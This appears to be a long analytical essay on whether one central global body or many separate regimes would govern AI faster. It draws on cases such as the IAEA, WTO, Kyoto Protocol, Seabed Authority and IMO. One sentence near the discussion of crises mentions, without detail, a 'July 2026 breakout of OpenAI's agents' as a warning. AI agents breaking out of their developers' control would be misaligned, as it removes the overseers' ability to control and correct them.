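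They acted partly because many climate measures also bring local benefits. A family that insulates its house pays less for heating whatever its neighbours do. Some AI rules, such as those against voice-cloning fraud, likewise protect the country that adopts them. A ban on building dangerous systems protects a country only if others join, so Ostrom's explanation gives less reason to expect early action on such bans.

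Ostrom acknowledged that the local and regional measures had not produced a major fall in global emissions by 2010. She also noted that factories could move to places without emissions limits, an effect known as leakage, and that governments that did nothing could free ride on the rest. Firms also gamed the rules. Almost 30% of the credits in one carbon market came from destroying HFC-23, a by-product of making refrigerants, and some firms appear to have made the gas mainly to earn money by destroying it. That market was part of the Kyoto Protocol, however, so global treaties can be gamed too.

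Evidence from elsewhere is also incomplete. Baldwin, Thiel and colleagues observe in *Empirical Research on Polycentric Governance* that people often assume polycentric governance is effective, and point to critical gaps in the research.

#### How independent the attempts are

The 65% figure also assumes that the ten forums are independent, but the same governments sit in many of them. If the United States opposes a measure and belongs to eight of the ten, those eight attempts will probably all fail. With two independent attempts left, the chance that at least one succeeds is 19%.

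A second forum can still help. After the United States vetoed the proposed International Panel on AI in 2019, the proposal quickly reappeared in 2020 as the Global Partnership on AI, with fifteen founding members. A proposal tied to one central body might have had no other forum. But Roberts and colleagues found in 2024 that the partnership had made little progress towards agreeing on meaningful governance, despite its narrow membership.

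Having many institutions also does not guarantee that any will work on the right problem. Morin and colleagues cite counts of more than 3,600 environmental agreements and 790 trade agreements, yet they list space junk, dying coral reefs and the recognition of migrants' qualifications as well-known problems that few institutions deal with. New agreements cluster around familiar subjects, so few or no institutions may be working on a new danger.

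Kerry and colleagues reply that a network spreads information quickly. They cite Metcalfe's law, under which a network's benefits grow with the square of the number of connected points. Ten institutions have 45 possible links between them, and a hundred have 4,950. A warning can travel along any of these links, but someone has to spend time maintaining each one. The internet, which Kerry and colleagues use as their model, grew quickly without a central governing body, but engineers have since had to add security and privacy that the original design lacked.

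### Why a central body may stay slow

A central body takes time to found, and critics expect it to remain slow afterwards. Cihon and colleagues warn that the features that make an institution stable may also stop it from adapting, and that it "might break before it bends". Their example is the International Labour Organization (ILO), which struggled to reform its participation and rule-making in the 1990s.

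Governments, employers and workers' representatives have shared control of the ILO since 1919. That division made sense when most industrial workers had one employer and could join a union, but Morin and colleagues think its founders would have designed it very differently in an age of gig work. Changing it is hard because those with seats usually have a say in any reform, and some would lose influence. Political scientists call this path dependence, meaning that early choices limit later ones. An AI body designed around today's chatbot companies could have the same trouble in ten years, when different companies or kinds of system might matter most.

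#### The dispute over the 2009 flu pandemic

A central body also gives lobbyists a single target. Cihon and colleagues cite the World Health Organization in 2009 as a case of undue corporate influence, though the evidence is less clear than they suggest.

By 29 April 2009, nine countries had reported infections with a new H1N1 flu virus. On 11 June, with cases confirmed in 74 countries and territories, the WHO declared a pandemic. The declaration triggered "sleeping contracts" for vaccines that several European governments had signed. The flu turned out to be moderate, and politicians began to ask who had influenced the WHO's decision.

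*The handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (Flynn, 2010) reports on an inquiry for a committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly. Some experts told the inquiry that such an early pandemic declaration was possible only because the WHO had removed disease severity from its criteria in May. The WHO also refused to name the members of the emergency committee that advised it. According to *Conflicts of interest and pandemic flu*, the committee had sixteen members, and nobody outside the WHO knew who they were. Flynn criticised this secrecy and raised concerns about the "possible influence" of drug companies, but this does not show that they had any.

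The WHO called claims of a fake pandemic "wrong and irresponsible" (Mara, 2010, *WHO Lashes Out As Council Of Europe Preps Hearing On Flu Pandemic*). Its adviser Keiji Fukuda told the Council of Europe's hearing that the industry had not improperly influenced the WHO's response, according to Pharmaceutical Technology Europe.

Whoever was right, this is an odd case to cite as evidence that central bodies are slow. The WHO took only six weeks to act after the virus had reached nine countries, and its critics thought it had overreacted. If companies did influence it, they made it faster. AI developers would more often want a regulator to wait, so a captured AI body would probably be slow, but the 2009 case is no evidence of that. The case does suggest that criticism for overreacting can slow a central body down. The WHO may have become more cautious afterwards, which would fit its late declaration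 of the Ebola emergency in 2014.

Separate regimes are also vulnerable to lobbying. *Industry Regulatory Capture and Transnational Standard Setting* describes growing industry participation in intergovernmental organisations, regulatory networks and private standards bodies. In 2020, the digital rights group Access Now left the Partnership on AI, a body founded by large technology companies and others. Roberts and colleagues report that Access Now had concluded the partnership was not changing its member companies' attitudes.

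More forums make lobbying more expensive, but this mainly hurts those with little money. A large AI company can afford to send people to ten sets of meetings much more easily than Barbados or most charities can. Cihon et al. and Morin et al. both accept that fragmentation makes it harder for poorer states to take part.

#### After a failure

Cihon and colleagues also worry that the public failure of a flagship AI institution could discredit better proposals for years. An ineffective institution that survived might be worse, because governments could point to it as a reason not to build another. With many regimes, one can fail while the others keep working.

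They give no historical example, but the 2009 UN climate conference in Copenhagen is a reasonable test. Roberts and colleagues describe it as the culmination of decades of failure to reach meaningful global agreements. Afterwards, climate governance shifted towards action by cities, companies and individual governments. But global negotiations continued, and states concluded the Paris Agreement six years later, though with weaker obligations than many had hoped for in Copenhagen.

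### Broad membership and weak rules

The Paris Agreement also shows a drawback of including everyone. Cihon and colleagues explain that negotiators expected a treaty with strong legal obligations to fail in the US Senate, so they chose a system of pledges and reviews that the president could join without the Senate's approval. Every country got a weaker agreement as a result, and the United States has since left it twice.

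Suppose ten countries are negotiating how long developers must test a model before release. Three would accept up to a year, six up to three months, and one only a week. If all ten have to agree, they will end up with a week. The three strictest countries could adopt the one-year rule among themselves at once, while a central body that wanted all ten to adopt it would have to keep negotiating, perhaps for a long time.

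Some broad agreements on AI have had little effect. All 193 members of UNESCO adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but Roberts and colleagues report that fewer than a quarter then worked with UNESCO to implement it. They add that the G20's principle of fairness is so vague that it is compatible with both bans on facial recognition in Europe and systems that recognise people's ethnicity in China.

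Separate regimes can avoid this because a few countries can start with strict rules and admit others later. Cihon and colleagues note that the successful regimes for trade and the ozone layer both gained members and deepened their commitments over time. They also mention the idea of splitting military AI governance into several treaties, so that a major power that rejected limits on using autonomous weapons might still accept common standards for testing them.

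However, countries that had no part in writing the rules may not want to join, which can delay full coverage. The Council of Europe opened a convention on cybercrime for signature in 2001, but Russia and others refused to join and pressed for a treaty negotiated at the UN, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. Still, governments that wanted to cooperate against cybercrime could start more than twenty years earlier because they had not waited for everyone.

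### Choosing the forum

Countries that dislike how negotiations are going can try another institution or create a new one. This forum shopping requires more than one forum, and it can speed up or slow down action.

The ban on anti-personnel landmines is the standard example of the first. In May 1996 the parties to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons tightened the rules on mines but did not ban them. That October, Canada invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a ban. Fourteen months later 122 governments signed it, but the United States, Russia and China did not sign.

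The same freedom can be used for delay, as happened with intellectual property. Developing countries wanted the UN Conference on Trade and Development to deal with intellectual property in trade. Cihon and colleagues describe how richer countries resisted, first by trying to move the subject to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then by taking it to the WTO over developing countries' protests. Forum shopping got the richer countries the forum they preferred, while developing countries lost years without getting what they wanted from an institution that was ready to take up their concerns.

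The difference seems to depend on who acted and whose cooperation they needed. The landmine campaigners could go ahead with willing governments because each country that destroyed its mines made some people safer. The United States has led most successful forum shopping, according to Cihon and colleagues, and a powerful country can use it to escape a rule as easily as to advance one.

Campaigners against autonomous weapons have considered copying the Ottawa approach. Governments began discussing these weapons in 2014 under the same convention that had failed to ban landmines, and by 2019 frustrated activists were threatening to take the issue elsewhere. A separate treaty might come sooner, but the countries with the most advanced weapons could ignore it, as they did the landmine ban. Companies may also be able to avoid a standard they find too demanding by following another, because at least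 four international bodies write AI standards, by Roberts and colleagues' count.

Supporters of separate regimes hope that such overlaps will resolve themselves, as they eventually did in trade. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947 and many regional, bilateral and sectoral agreements gradually came together in the WTO, which opened in 1995. The regimes did organise themselves, but it took forty-eight years, and Cihon and colleagues write that forum shopping and inaction prevailed for many of those years.

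### A stronger network for AI

Roberts and colleagues call the present patchwork a weak regime complex because its institutions mostly work in isolation. They want to strengthen it by aligning targets, sharing more information and creating ways to resolve conflicts. They think an expert body would give everyone a common basis for action, as the UN's climate panel does, and suggest that the OECD fill that role for now. They admit that actors in a regime complex can shirk or break their promises, but think it could make progress in one forum while politics blocked another, and could adapt as the technology changed. The Carnegie Endowment paper is also cautious, warning of gaps and forum shopping. It treats the governance of cyberspace as an example of how far rivalry between major powers can fragment a regime complex.

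A closely coordinated group of regimes would probably make its first move later than a loosely coordinated one, because institutions that have to align their targets need to consult each other. If ten forums all wait for the same expert report, they are no longer acting independently, so it is less likely that one of them will act early. Once one does act, though, the others might follow more quickly.

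Roberts and colleagues reject an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency partly because, in their view, AI lacks the physical bottlenecks of nuclear materials. Belfield's account of the concentrated chip supply chain suggests that AI does have such a bottleneck, at least for systems that need huge amounts of computing power. The two claims are easier to reconcile if they are applied to different problems. No agency could control every use of AI in hiring or medicine by controlling chips, but it might control the training of the largest models that way.

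For those models, Roberts and colleagues suggest that agreement among China, the European Union and the United States could be enough to reduce the key risks. Three parties are few enough to meet informally and act without a universal treaty. But they are not like-minded, and like-mindedness is half of Morin and colleagues' explanation for why small groups are fast. Kerry and colleagues likewise see no path to a broader consensus on military AI until the United States and China agree. The G7 can move quickly on AI partly because China isn't a member, but getting China's consent is part of what makes agreement on the most dangerous systems slow.

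## The case that state power and design matter more than structure

If the slowest part of reaching an AI agreement is getting Washington and Beijing to want it, the choice between one governance body and many may not matter much. Near the end of their 2020 paper, Cihon and colleagues warned that states could successfully centralise AI governance and still leave the main obstacle in place, because that obstacle might be geopolitical.

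The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank are centralised and powerful, but they also had the express support of the United States, and they may simply have given American power an institutional form. States that lead in autonomous weapons and cyber operations have broadly opposed treaties on either, and a new central body would not remove that opposition. Founding one could also use up diplomats' limited attention and take the subject away from institutions that already have experience of it.

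### Design and monitoring

Cihon and colleagues think how brittle a central body is depends far more on its design than on its being central. States could make its rules expire unless members renew them, schedule regular renegotiations, or start with one subject and add others later.

The speed threshold that the United States used in the 1990s to define a "supercomputer" shows why rules need updating. Maas writes in *Infrequently asked questions about my new book 'Architectures of Global AI Governance'* that the government revised it six times in under a decade, from 195 million theoretical operations per second in 1991 to 85,000 million by 2001. Without those revisions, the rule would have covered machines more than 400 times slower than the ones that concerned the government. One government could make all six changes alone, but there would probably have been fewer if each had needed the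 consent of every UN member.

Until somebody proposes a good central design, Cihon and colleagues recommend monitoring the existing institutions for three things:

- **Conflict:** whether their rules and principles contradict each other, as when one body tells developers to keep records that another tells them to delete.
- **Coordination:** whether they take steps to complement each other, for example through joint projects.
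- **Catalyst:** whether they fill gaps without being told to. In 2020 no international law clearly covered AI-enabled cyberwarfare or machines that outperform people at every task.

Researchers could survey officials, map which institutions cite each other, and use software to find contradictions between the institutions' documents. The OECD's AI observatory or a UN coordinating board could then review the results regularly to inform a decision on whether to centralise further.

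Gap-filling is the closest of these to a measure of speed, but the scheme does not record when a gap appeared or why it is still open. It therefore does not distinguish gaps that nobody has noticed from gaps that remain because a major power has blocked every attempt to fill them. A better forecasting office might help with unnoticed gaps but would do little about a major power's veto.

### Maas's book and the question of who "we" are

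Matthijs Maas, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, returned to the subject in *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025). He argues that AI's course is not preordained and that people choose how to govern it. He also expects many approaches to be too static, because AI's uses, international law and the institutions will keep changing.

Maas leans towards many centres of decision because he thinks they adapt better to rapid change, but his method considers political viability before structure instead of seeking the best institution in the abstract. *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance* (Rayón-Viña, 2026) describes the steps. An analyst asks where a new regime would come from and whether it is politically viable, maps the existing institutions, and tracks whether they are drifting apart or together. The analyst then assesses how effective and legitimate the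 result is, and only after that designs a strategy to improve it.

Maas also points out that a regime can be effective without being a centralised worldwide treaty, and that the conditions for governing technology have shifted suddenly in the past. A major power's refusal today might not last. On this view, good designs are worth preparing even while nobody will adopt them.

Rayón-Viña and Chesterman both think the book says too little about power. Rayón-Viña says it barely explains why anyone who profits from secrecy or speed would accept limits. Chesterman counts more than 400 uses of the word "we" and objects that the word obscures who would have to act. A minister in Nairobi, the head of a laboratory in San Francisco and the leadership in Beijing may all agree that "we" should govern AI, but they have different powers and little reason to use them for the same purpose.

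### Firms and the states that host them

Chesterman argues in *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026) that a small number of companies in a few countries decide what frontier AI to build, how quickly, with what safeguards, and when to release it. The difficulty, in Chesterman's account, is that users have an interest in restraint but almost no leverage over the companies, which have no interest in limiting themselves if it costs them profits.

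International organisations have trouble regulating AI companies directly. The UN General Assembly's first resolution on regulating AI, passed in 2024, calls on states to avoid systems that put human rights at undue risk but only "encourages" the private sector to obey the law. A company's host government would probably have to turn a global AI body's binding decision into domestic law before the company had to comply. That would take time, and the government could block the decision altogether.

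Companies also affect how soon anyone recognises a problem. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, notes that Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, less than the major laboratories spend in a week. Most regulators cannot test frontier models independently, so they rely on what developers tell them. Industry knows much more about AI than governments do, and a few states have much more at stake than the rest. Older legal research cited by Cihon and colleagues found that central regimes for new technologies make slow progress under either condition.

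Host states can still overpower their companies when they want to. In the early nineteenth century, the East India Company controlled half of global trade and had its own army. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, Parliament took only a year to transfer the company's territories and armies to the British Crown. According to *Silicon Sovereigns*, China's campaign against its technology companies between 2020 and 2023 wiped trillions of dollars off their value.

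The United States has comparable power over AI through its controls on advanced chips, but its policy depends on who is in office. The Biden administration adopted controls on the weights of some advanced models (the numbers that a model learns in training) in January 2025, and the Trump administration declined to enforce them. By 2026, cybersecurity worries had led the Trump administration to arrange for the government to examine frontier models before release, although companies take part voluntarily. No international body had to approve any of these decisions. Much of the delay therefore seems to come from host states' choices rather than from limits on their power.

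### Whether change needs a crisis

Chesterman argues that those states would need a crisis to choose differently, because "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis". The First World War led to the League of Nations and the Second to the UN. The International Atomic Energy Agency followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

Wilkinson and colleagues apply a similar argument to foresight. They think international AI governance has failed because the main players' interests make coordination close to impossible, "not due to a lack of foresight". Experts had long understood the risks of nuclear accidents and bank failures, they write, but governments acted only after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 and the financial crisis of 2007–08. A crisis makes inaction more damaging and vetoes harder to sustain, so decisions stuck for years can suddenly go through.

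It is too strong to say that a successful institution requires a crisis, though. Anyone who looks back from a successful institution will usually find a war or disaster not long before it. The WTO opened in 1995 without a crisis on that scale, and Chesterman himself treats the Montreal Protocol as a case of swift action. Some crises also lead to little effective action. Wilkinson and colleagues describe the response to COVID-19 as disjointed, even though the World Health Organization had existed for decades.

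Wilkinson and colleagues suggest several reasons why the financial crisis was handled better. It hurt all the major economies at once, and officials understood how the panic was spreading. They also had central banks, finance ministries and the G20 ready to use, and an existing forum of regulators became the Financial Stability Board. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that crises speed up the work of existing institutions but rarely create new ones.

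Chesterman's examples suggest that crises can also create new institutions, but the League, the UN and the atomic agency all followed world wars. A smaller shock may only strengthen institutions that already exist, which would be a reason to set up even a weak AI body in advance. The July 2026 breakout of OpenAI's agents was a serious warning, but unlike the financial crisis, it did not hurt every major power at once.

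Even if governments don't act until a crisis, foresight can still help them respond faster. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft treaties in advance so that they can adopt them quickly when an AI crisis occurs, because the political opportunity ends once attention moves elsewhere.

### What consent does to the timetable

The UN Security Council shows how a central body can be left waiting for its members. In the UN Charter of 1945, they promised to negotiate agreements "as soon as possible" to put armed forces at the Council's disposal. As Chesterman recounts in *Silicon Sovereigns*, they have not concluded a single one. The committee of military officers who were to advise on commanding these forces reported in 1948 that it could not complete its task, and it still meets with no formal agenda items.

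The illustrative model can also include consent. Suppose only three jurisdictions matter, and an existing central body needs all three to agree. As before, the body takes 2 years to decide, and each separate regime takes 3 years on average. In the last two columns, one state refuses to act until 8 years after the problem arrives. The central body's staff can draft a rule while they wait, but the reluctant state starts work on its own law only once it agrees to act.

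| Average time from the arrival of the problem, in years (illustrative) | All willing, no warning | All willing, 2-year warning | One refuses, no warning | One refuses, 2-year warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First of three separate regimes acts | 1.0 | −1.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Last of three separate regimes acts | 5.5 | 3.5 | 11.2 | 11.1 |
| Existing central body acts | 2.0 | 0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

If one state refuses, the warning saves the central body no time, but it lets the first willing state act half a year before the problem arrives. That would be enough for a problem each country can solve domestically, but not for a ban that every country has to join.

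When all three states are willing, the last separate regime finishes in 5.5 years instead of 11.2. The central body still finishes 3.5 years sooner, so structure matters even when states consent. In this example, the central body needs the first 2 years to decide anyway, so a refusal delays it by more than those 3.5 years only if the refusal lasts beyond 5.5 years after the problem arrives. The gap might be smaller in practice, because three governments that wanted the same rule could agree on a text and copy it into their own laws.

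A leading state can also create an arrangement it wants without a global body. Since December 2025 the United States has led Pax Silica, a coalition on chips, computing power and critical minerals. Membership depends on political alignment, according to theglobal.blog's *The politics of inevitability* (2026). Pax Silica was set up to secure supplies, however, and a coalition to restrain its own members' developers would be harder to form.

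Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, objects that this focus on the United States and China overlooks other forums that are already aligning. But those forums are aligning on how to apply AI to shared problems, without demanding uniform rules. They could make progress on that and still have little effect on what the leading developers build.

### Whether an institution can change what states want

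Roberts and colleagues distinguish "first-order" cooperation problems, which come from rivalry and mistrust between states, from "second-order" problems, which come from badly functioning institutions. They argue that institutions can reduce rivalry by giving states a framework for cooperation and a way to communicate. If so, an institution might help produce the state consent it needs.

A small game shows when this could work. Two rival states each choose whether to restrain their AI developers or race. Each values mutual restraint at 3 and a mutual race at 2. If only one state races, it gets 2.5 and its rival gets 0. If a state thinks its rival will show restraint with probability *p*, restraint is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so the state should restrain its developers only if *p* is above 0.8.

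A state that is 60% confident that its rival will stop will race, even though it would prefer that both stopped. If inspectors raised its confidence to 90%, it would decide to stop, even with the same goals.

Now suppose that racing alone is worth 4, because the winner expects a lasting advantage. Racing is then worth 2 + 2*p*, which is more than 3*p* even when the rival is certain to hold back, so reassurance alone cannot help. The institution would need a penalty that brought the value of racing alone below 3, such as the loss of trade that some certification proposals include. A state that expected to win the race would have to accept that penalty beforehand.

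Chatham House's description of the competition sounds more like this second game. Both governments hope AI will give them an advantage no rival could match. But scientific evidence could also change the value of winning. If leaders became convinced that an uncontrollable system would endanger the country that built it, racing alone would look much less attractive, even without a penalty.

Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) suggests that scientist-led efforts such as the International AI Safety Report can build trust in evidence across political divides. But trust in evidence does not guarantee action. Chesterman points out that action on climate change remains difficult even though climate scientists have reached a fairly clear consensus. There is no such consensus on AI yet, and the developers who hold most of the relevant data have commercial reasons to withhold it.

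Wilkinson and colleagues say China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. The chip checks that Belfield proposed might avoid this objection, since they would show only whether a chip was in use, but they would also give a suspicious rival less reassurance. American chip controls could help to enforce an agreement, but a Chinese delegate told the Security Council in 2023 that the controls undermined the prospects for reaching one.

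States also have to agree to an institution before it can influence them. They have already accepted a scientific panel, which can advise but not inspect. An inspectorate would do more to reduce states' fear of being undercut, but founding one requires much of the trust it is supposed to create.

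## How long central bodies took with earlier technologies

The United States and the Soviet Union had little trust in each other in the 1950s, but they still helped found a nuclear inspectorate in under four years. Some other central bodies took decades to open, and at least one never did. Founding time and operating time should be measured separately, because a body that was founded quickly may act slowly, or the other way round.

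### Nuclear energy

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international atomic energy agency to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953. Governments approved the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in October 1956, and it entered into force on 29 July 1957. Founding the agency therefore took about 3.6 years, slightly less than the four years in the illustrative model.

However, this was the second attempt. In June 1946 the United States had proposed an authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity in the world. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and by the time Eisenhower spoke, both the Soviet Union and Britain had tested bombs. Counted from 1946, founding the IAEA took eleven years and produced a much weaker body than the one first proposed. Its job was to spread peaceful nuclear technology and check that the countries it helped did not use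 that help to make weapons. It had no authority over existing arsenals.

The IAEA also started without working rules for its safeguards, the checks meant to detect anyone diverting nuclear material to weapons. When Japan asked it for three tonnes of uranium in 1959, its board had to devise safeguards for that one case. The board approved general rules in January 1961, three and a half years after the agency was founded, and they covered only small reactors. Work went faster after the Soviet Union dropped its opposition to safeguards in 1963. The board extended the rules to large reactors a year later, and in 1971 it approved a model agreement for inspecting all of a country's peaceful nuclear material.

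In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting for years. The agency began a reform in 1993 and named it "93+2" because it expected to need two years. The reform took four years and produced the Additional Protocol in May 1997, six years after the discovery. The protocol gives inspectors more information and access to more places, but each country could still decide whether to accept it. Iran signed it in 2003 and stopped applying it in 2006.

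The IAEA was much quicker after Chernobyl. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and on 26 September governments meeting at the agency adopted a treaty that requires countries to report accidents that could spread radiation across borders. It entered into force a month later. The drafters had a head start because the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on the subject the year before.

In *A theory of international technology regulation*, Florian Rabitz describes a similar pattern. The nuclear agreements of the 1980s and 1990s closely mirrored voluntary arrangements from the 1960s and 1970s. Rabitz treats this as a weakness, since states made old rules binding without changing much of their content. The Chernobyl treaty fits that criticism, because reporting an accident does not make reactors safer, and a treaty on the safety of nuclear power stations followed only in 1994. But it is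 also the best case here of preparation saving time, because a central body already had a text ready and governments took it up as soon as they wanted one.

### Trade

Cihon and colleagues use trade to show that negotiations slow down as more countries join. In their figures, 19 countries took 8 months to agree a 26% tariff cut in 1947, under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). The Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, took 91 months to achieve a 38% cut among 125 parties.

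The official dates support the second figure. Ministers launched the Uruguay Round on 20 September 1986 and signed the results on 15 April 1994, almost exactly 91 months later. The first figure is less accurate, since the 1947 conference in Geneva lasted just under seven months and 23 governments signed its final act. Correcting it makes the contrast slightly larger.

The agenda had grown along with the number of countries. In 1947 the negotiators dealt mostly with tariffs on goods. The Uruguay Round also covered services, intellectual property, farm subsidies and a new system for settling disputes, and it created the WTO. A round with 125 parties that discussed only tariffs might have finished much sooner, so we cannot work out from these figures how much of the delay came from the larger membership.

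In late 1945 the United States proposed an International Trade Organization, with rules on employment, investment and commodities as well as tariffs. Fifty-three countries signed its charter in March 1948, but the US Congress never approved it, and President Truman's administration gave up in December 1950, after five years of work. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a narrower agreement meant as a stopgap until the organization was set up, took effect provisionally in January 1948 and lasted until 1995.

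The stopgap may have come first partly because governments expected it to be temporary. James Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) models cooperation in two stages, in which states bargain over the terms of a deal and then have to keep it. Fearon shows that states can bargain harder and delay agreement when they expect to deal with each other for a long time. Political scientists had generally thought that this expectation made cooperation easier, because a state that cheated would lose more future benefits, and Fearon agrees that it helps to enforce a deal.

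Suppose better terms would be worth $100 million a year to a country, and holding out for them would cost it $300 million. If the agreement will last two years, the country should sign now. If it will last thirty, the better terms are worth $3 billion (ignoring interest), so the country has good reason to hold out. States would have a lot to argue about in setting up a permanent AI body with power over the whole industry. Cihon and colleagues suggested expiry dates to keep an institution adaptable, and on Fearon's account they might also make it quicker to found. However, states would have to negotiate again when the rules expired.

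The WTO was founded fairly quickly. Canada proposed such an organisation in April 1990, during the Uruguay Round, and it opened in January 1995. But it has struggled to make new rules since. Its members began negotiating limits on harmful fishing subsidies in November 2001 and agreed on them in June 2022. This took over twenty years even though the pressure on fish stocks was widely known throughout and a powerful central body was responsible for the subject.

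### Climate

The Kyoto Protocol took about 9.9 years from the agreement to start negotiating to its entry into force. Governments made that agreement in Berlin in April 1995 and adopted the protocol on 11 December 1997, after two years and eight months of talks. It entered into force seven years and two months later, on 16 February 2005. Cihon and colleagues round these periods up to three and eight years, which gives a total of 11.

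Most of the delay came from the Kyoto Protocol's conditions for entry into force. At least 55 countries had to ratify, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, with about 36%, announced in 2001 that it would not ratify. Even after most of the other industrialised countries had joined, the protocol could not take effect without Russia, which had about 17% and ratified in November 2004.

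To enter into force, the Paris Agreement also needed 55 countries and 55% of emissions, this time of global emissions. It met that threshold and took effect less than eleven months after its adoption in December 2015. Including four years of talks, it took about half as long as Kyoto. Governments joined more readily because it let each choose its own target, so Kyoto's slowness probably shouldn't be generalised to all climate treaties.

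Neither agreement created a body with authority over the others, so they are evidence about how long a demanding global rule takes, not about centralisation itself.

### The deep seabed

The International Seabed Authority is the closest historical test of the foresight argument, because states founded it before anyone was mining the deep ocean floor commercially. In November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, warned that technology would soon let the countries that could afford it exploit the seabed. He proposed a treaty and an agency to manage the seabed for everyone. The UN's conference on the law of the sea opened in 1973 and finished the treaty in 1982. The Authority came into existence when the treaty entered into force on 16 November 1994, 27 years after Pardo's proposal.

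The warning was early. In the 1970s many people expected commercial mining within about a decade, but metal prices fell and the industry did not develop. Meanwhile, the negotiators had written detailed terms for it, including limits on production and a requirement that mining companies share their technology. The United States voted against the treaty in 1982 largely because of these terms, and several other industrialised countries also stayed out. A second agreement, in July 1994, removed or softened the terms before anyone had mined under them.

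The Authority adopted its first rules on exploration in July 2000, less than six years after it came into existence. By July 2026 it had issued 31 exploration contracts, according to *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026), a press release from the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group.

Rules for commercial mining have been much harder to agree on. The Authority began consulting on a mining code in 2014. Under the 1994 agreement, if a member state tells the Authority that one of its companies intends to apply to mine, the Authority's council has two years to finish the rules. Nauru used this provision in June 2021. The two years ran out in July 2023 without a code, and members also missed a later target of 2025. The council delayed the rules again when it met from 13 to 24 July 2026, as Eco-Business reports in *UN regulator delays deep-sea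 mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*. The Authority's annual session then ended without agreement on a code (dpa-AFX's *Tiefseebergbau*, 2026).

The council has to adopt such rules by consensus, and many governments don't want mining to start. The Center for Biological Diversity counts more than 40 that support a moratorium until scientists know more about the environmental risks. MiningMX's *Deep-sea mining sparks fierce global debate ahead of COP31* (2026) reports that in November 2026 states were pressing for a ban before the COP31 climate summit. An unfinished code suits these governments, so not all of the delay is evidence that the Authority cannot work faster.

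The United States never joined the treaty and has stopped waiting for the Authority. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up mining permits under a 1980 US law, and the US subsidiary of a Canadian firm, The Metals Company, applied within days. Two of the firm's other subsidiaries, which hold contracts from the Authority, have taken the Authority to court. *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) describes the case as the first between opposing parties in the Seabed Disputes Chamber, and the first in which a court examines the limits of the Authority's discretion.

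Foresight therefore led to an institution in time, since the Geneva Environment Network's *Deep-Sea Mining Governance and the Role of Geneva* still places the industry in its exploration phase. However, acting early did not produce a set of rules or bind the country most likely to mine first.

### Autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, shows how an established specialist body handles a new technology. Governments agreed its founding treaty in March 1948, but it entered into force only in March 1958. By the time crewless ships became practical, the IMO had been writing safety rules for more than half a century.

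In February 2017 nine governments, including those of Norway, Japan and the United States, asked the International Maritime Organization (IMO) to review which of its rules autonomous ships would break (*Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, IMO, 2017). The IMO's safety committee added the subject to its agenda four months later. The committee wanted to take "a proactive and leading role" and expected the review to last until mid-2020, according to the record of its 98th session (IMO, 2017).

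The review started in 2018, and the safety committee finished its part in May 2021. One difficulty was that maritime law gives many duties to the "master" and "crew". If somebody in an office in Oslo steers a ship off Scotland, lawyers need to know whether that person is the master, a seafarer or neither. Two other committees had to examine the treaties on liability and port formalities, and the last committee finished in May 2022. In June 2019, during the review, the IMO issued interim guidelines for trials, a little over two years after the original request.

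Work on a full code began in April 2022, and the timetable soon slipped, as three of the IMO's own documents record.

| Stage of the code | Planned in April 2022 (IMO, *MSC 105*) | Planned in December 2024 (IMO, *Autonomous shipping*) | Position in May 2026 (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary code adopted | Second half of 2024 | May 2026 | Done |
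| Binding code in force | January 2028 | January 2032 | Still planned for January 2032 |

The voluntary code took effect on 1 July 2026. It covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). If the binding version arrives on schedule, it will come almost fifteen years after the nine governments made their request.

The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, said the code demonstrated the organisation's ability to "anticipate and shape the future of shipping". This claim has some merit, because crewless ships are still rare and a binding code in 2032 might arrive before they become common. Panos Stavrakakis, a specialist on autonomous ships at an engineers' institute, quoted in IMarEST's *MASS Code* (2026), expects uptake to be slow because shipowners are conservative. If the industry needs fifteen years, a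 regulator that takes nine will still be in time.

The difficulty of the subject also affects how long a central body takes. In early December 2026 the same organisation again failed to agree on its plan to cut shipping's greenhouse gas emissions and put off further talks until 2027, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026). The organisation had the same staff, members and headquarters as for the ship code, but the emissions plan would cost shipping companies money and hurt some oil producers. The ship code is voluntary and helps companies that want to use the technology.

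### Rules that need no amendment

The ship code sets goals, such as being as safe as a conventional ship, and lets owners decide how to meet them. Such wording may save time later. In *Convergent Flexibility* (2026), Justin Key Canfil argues that law can keep up with technology if its terms are general rather than vague.

Suppose a town council wants to keep traffic out of a park. A ban on "cars, motorcycles and lorries" does not cover electric scooters when they appear. A ban on "nuisances" is vague, so people will argue about whether it includes scooters. A ban on "motor vehicles" is general and covers scooters as soon as they appear.

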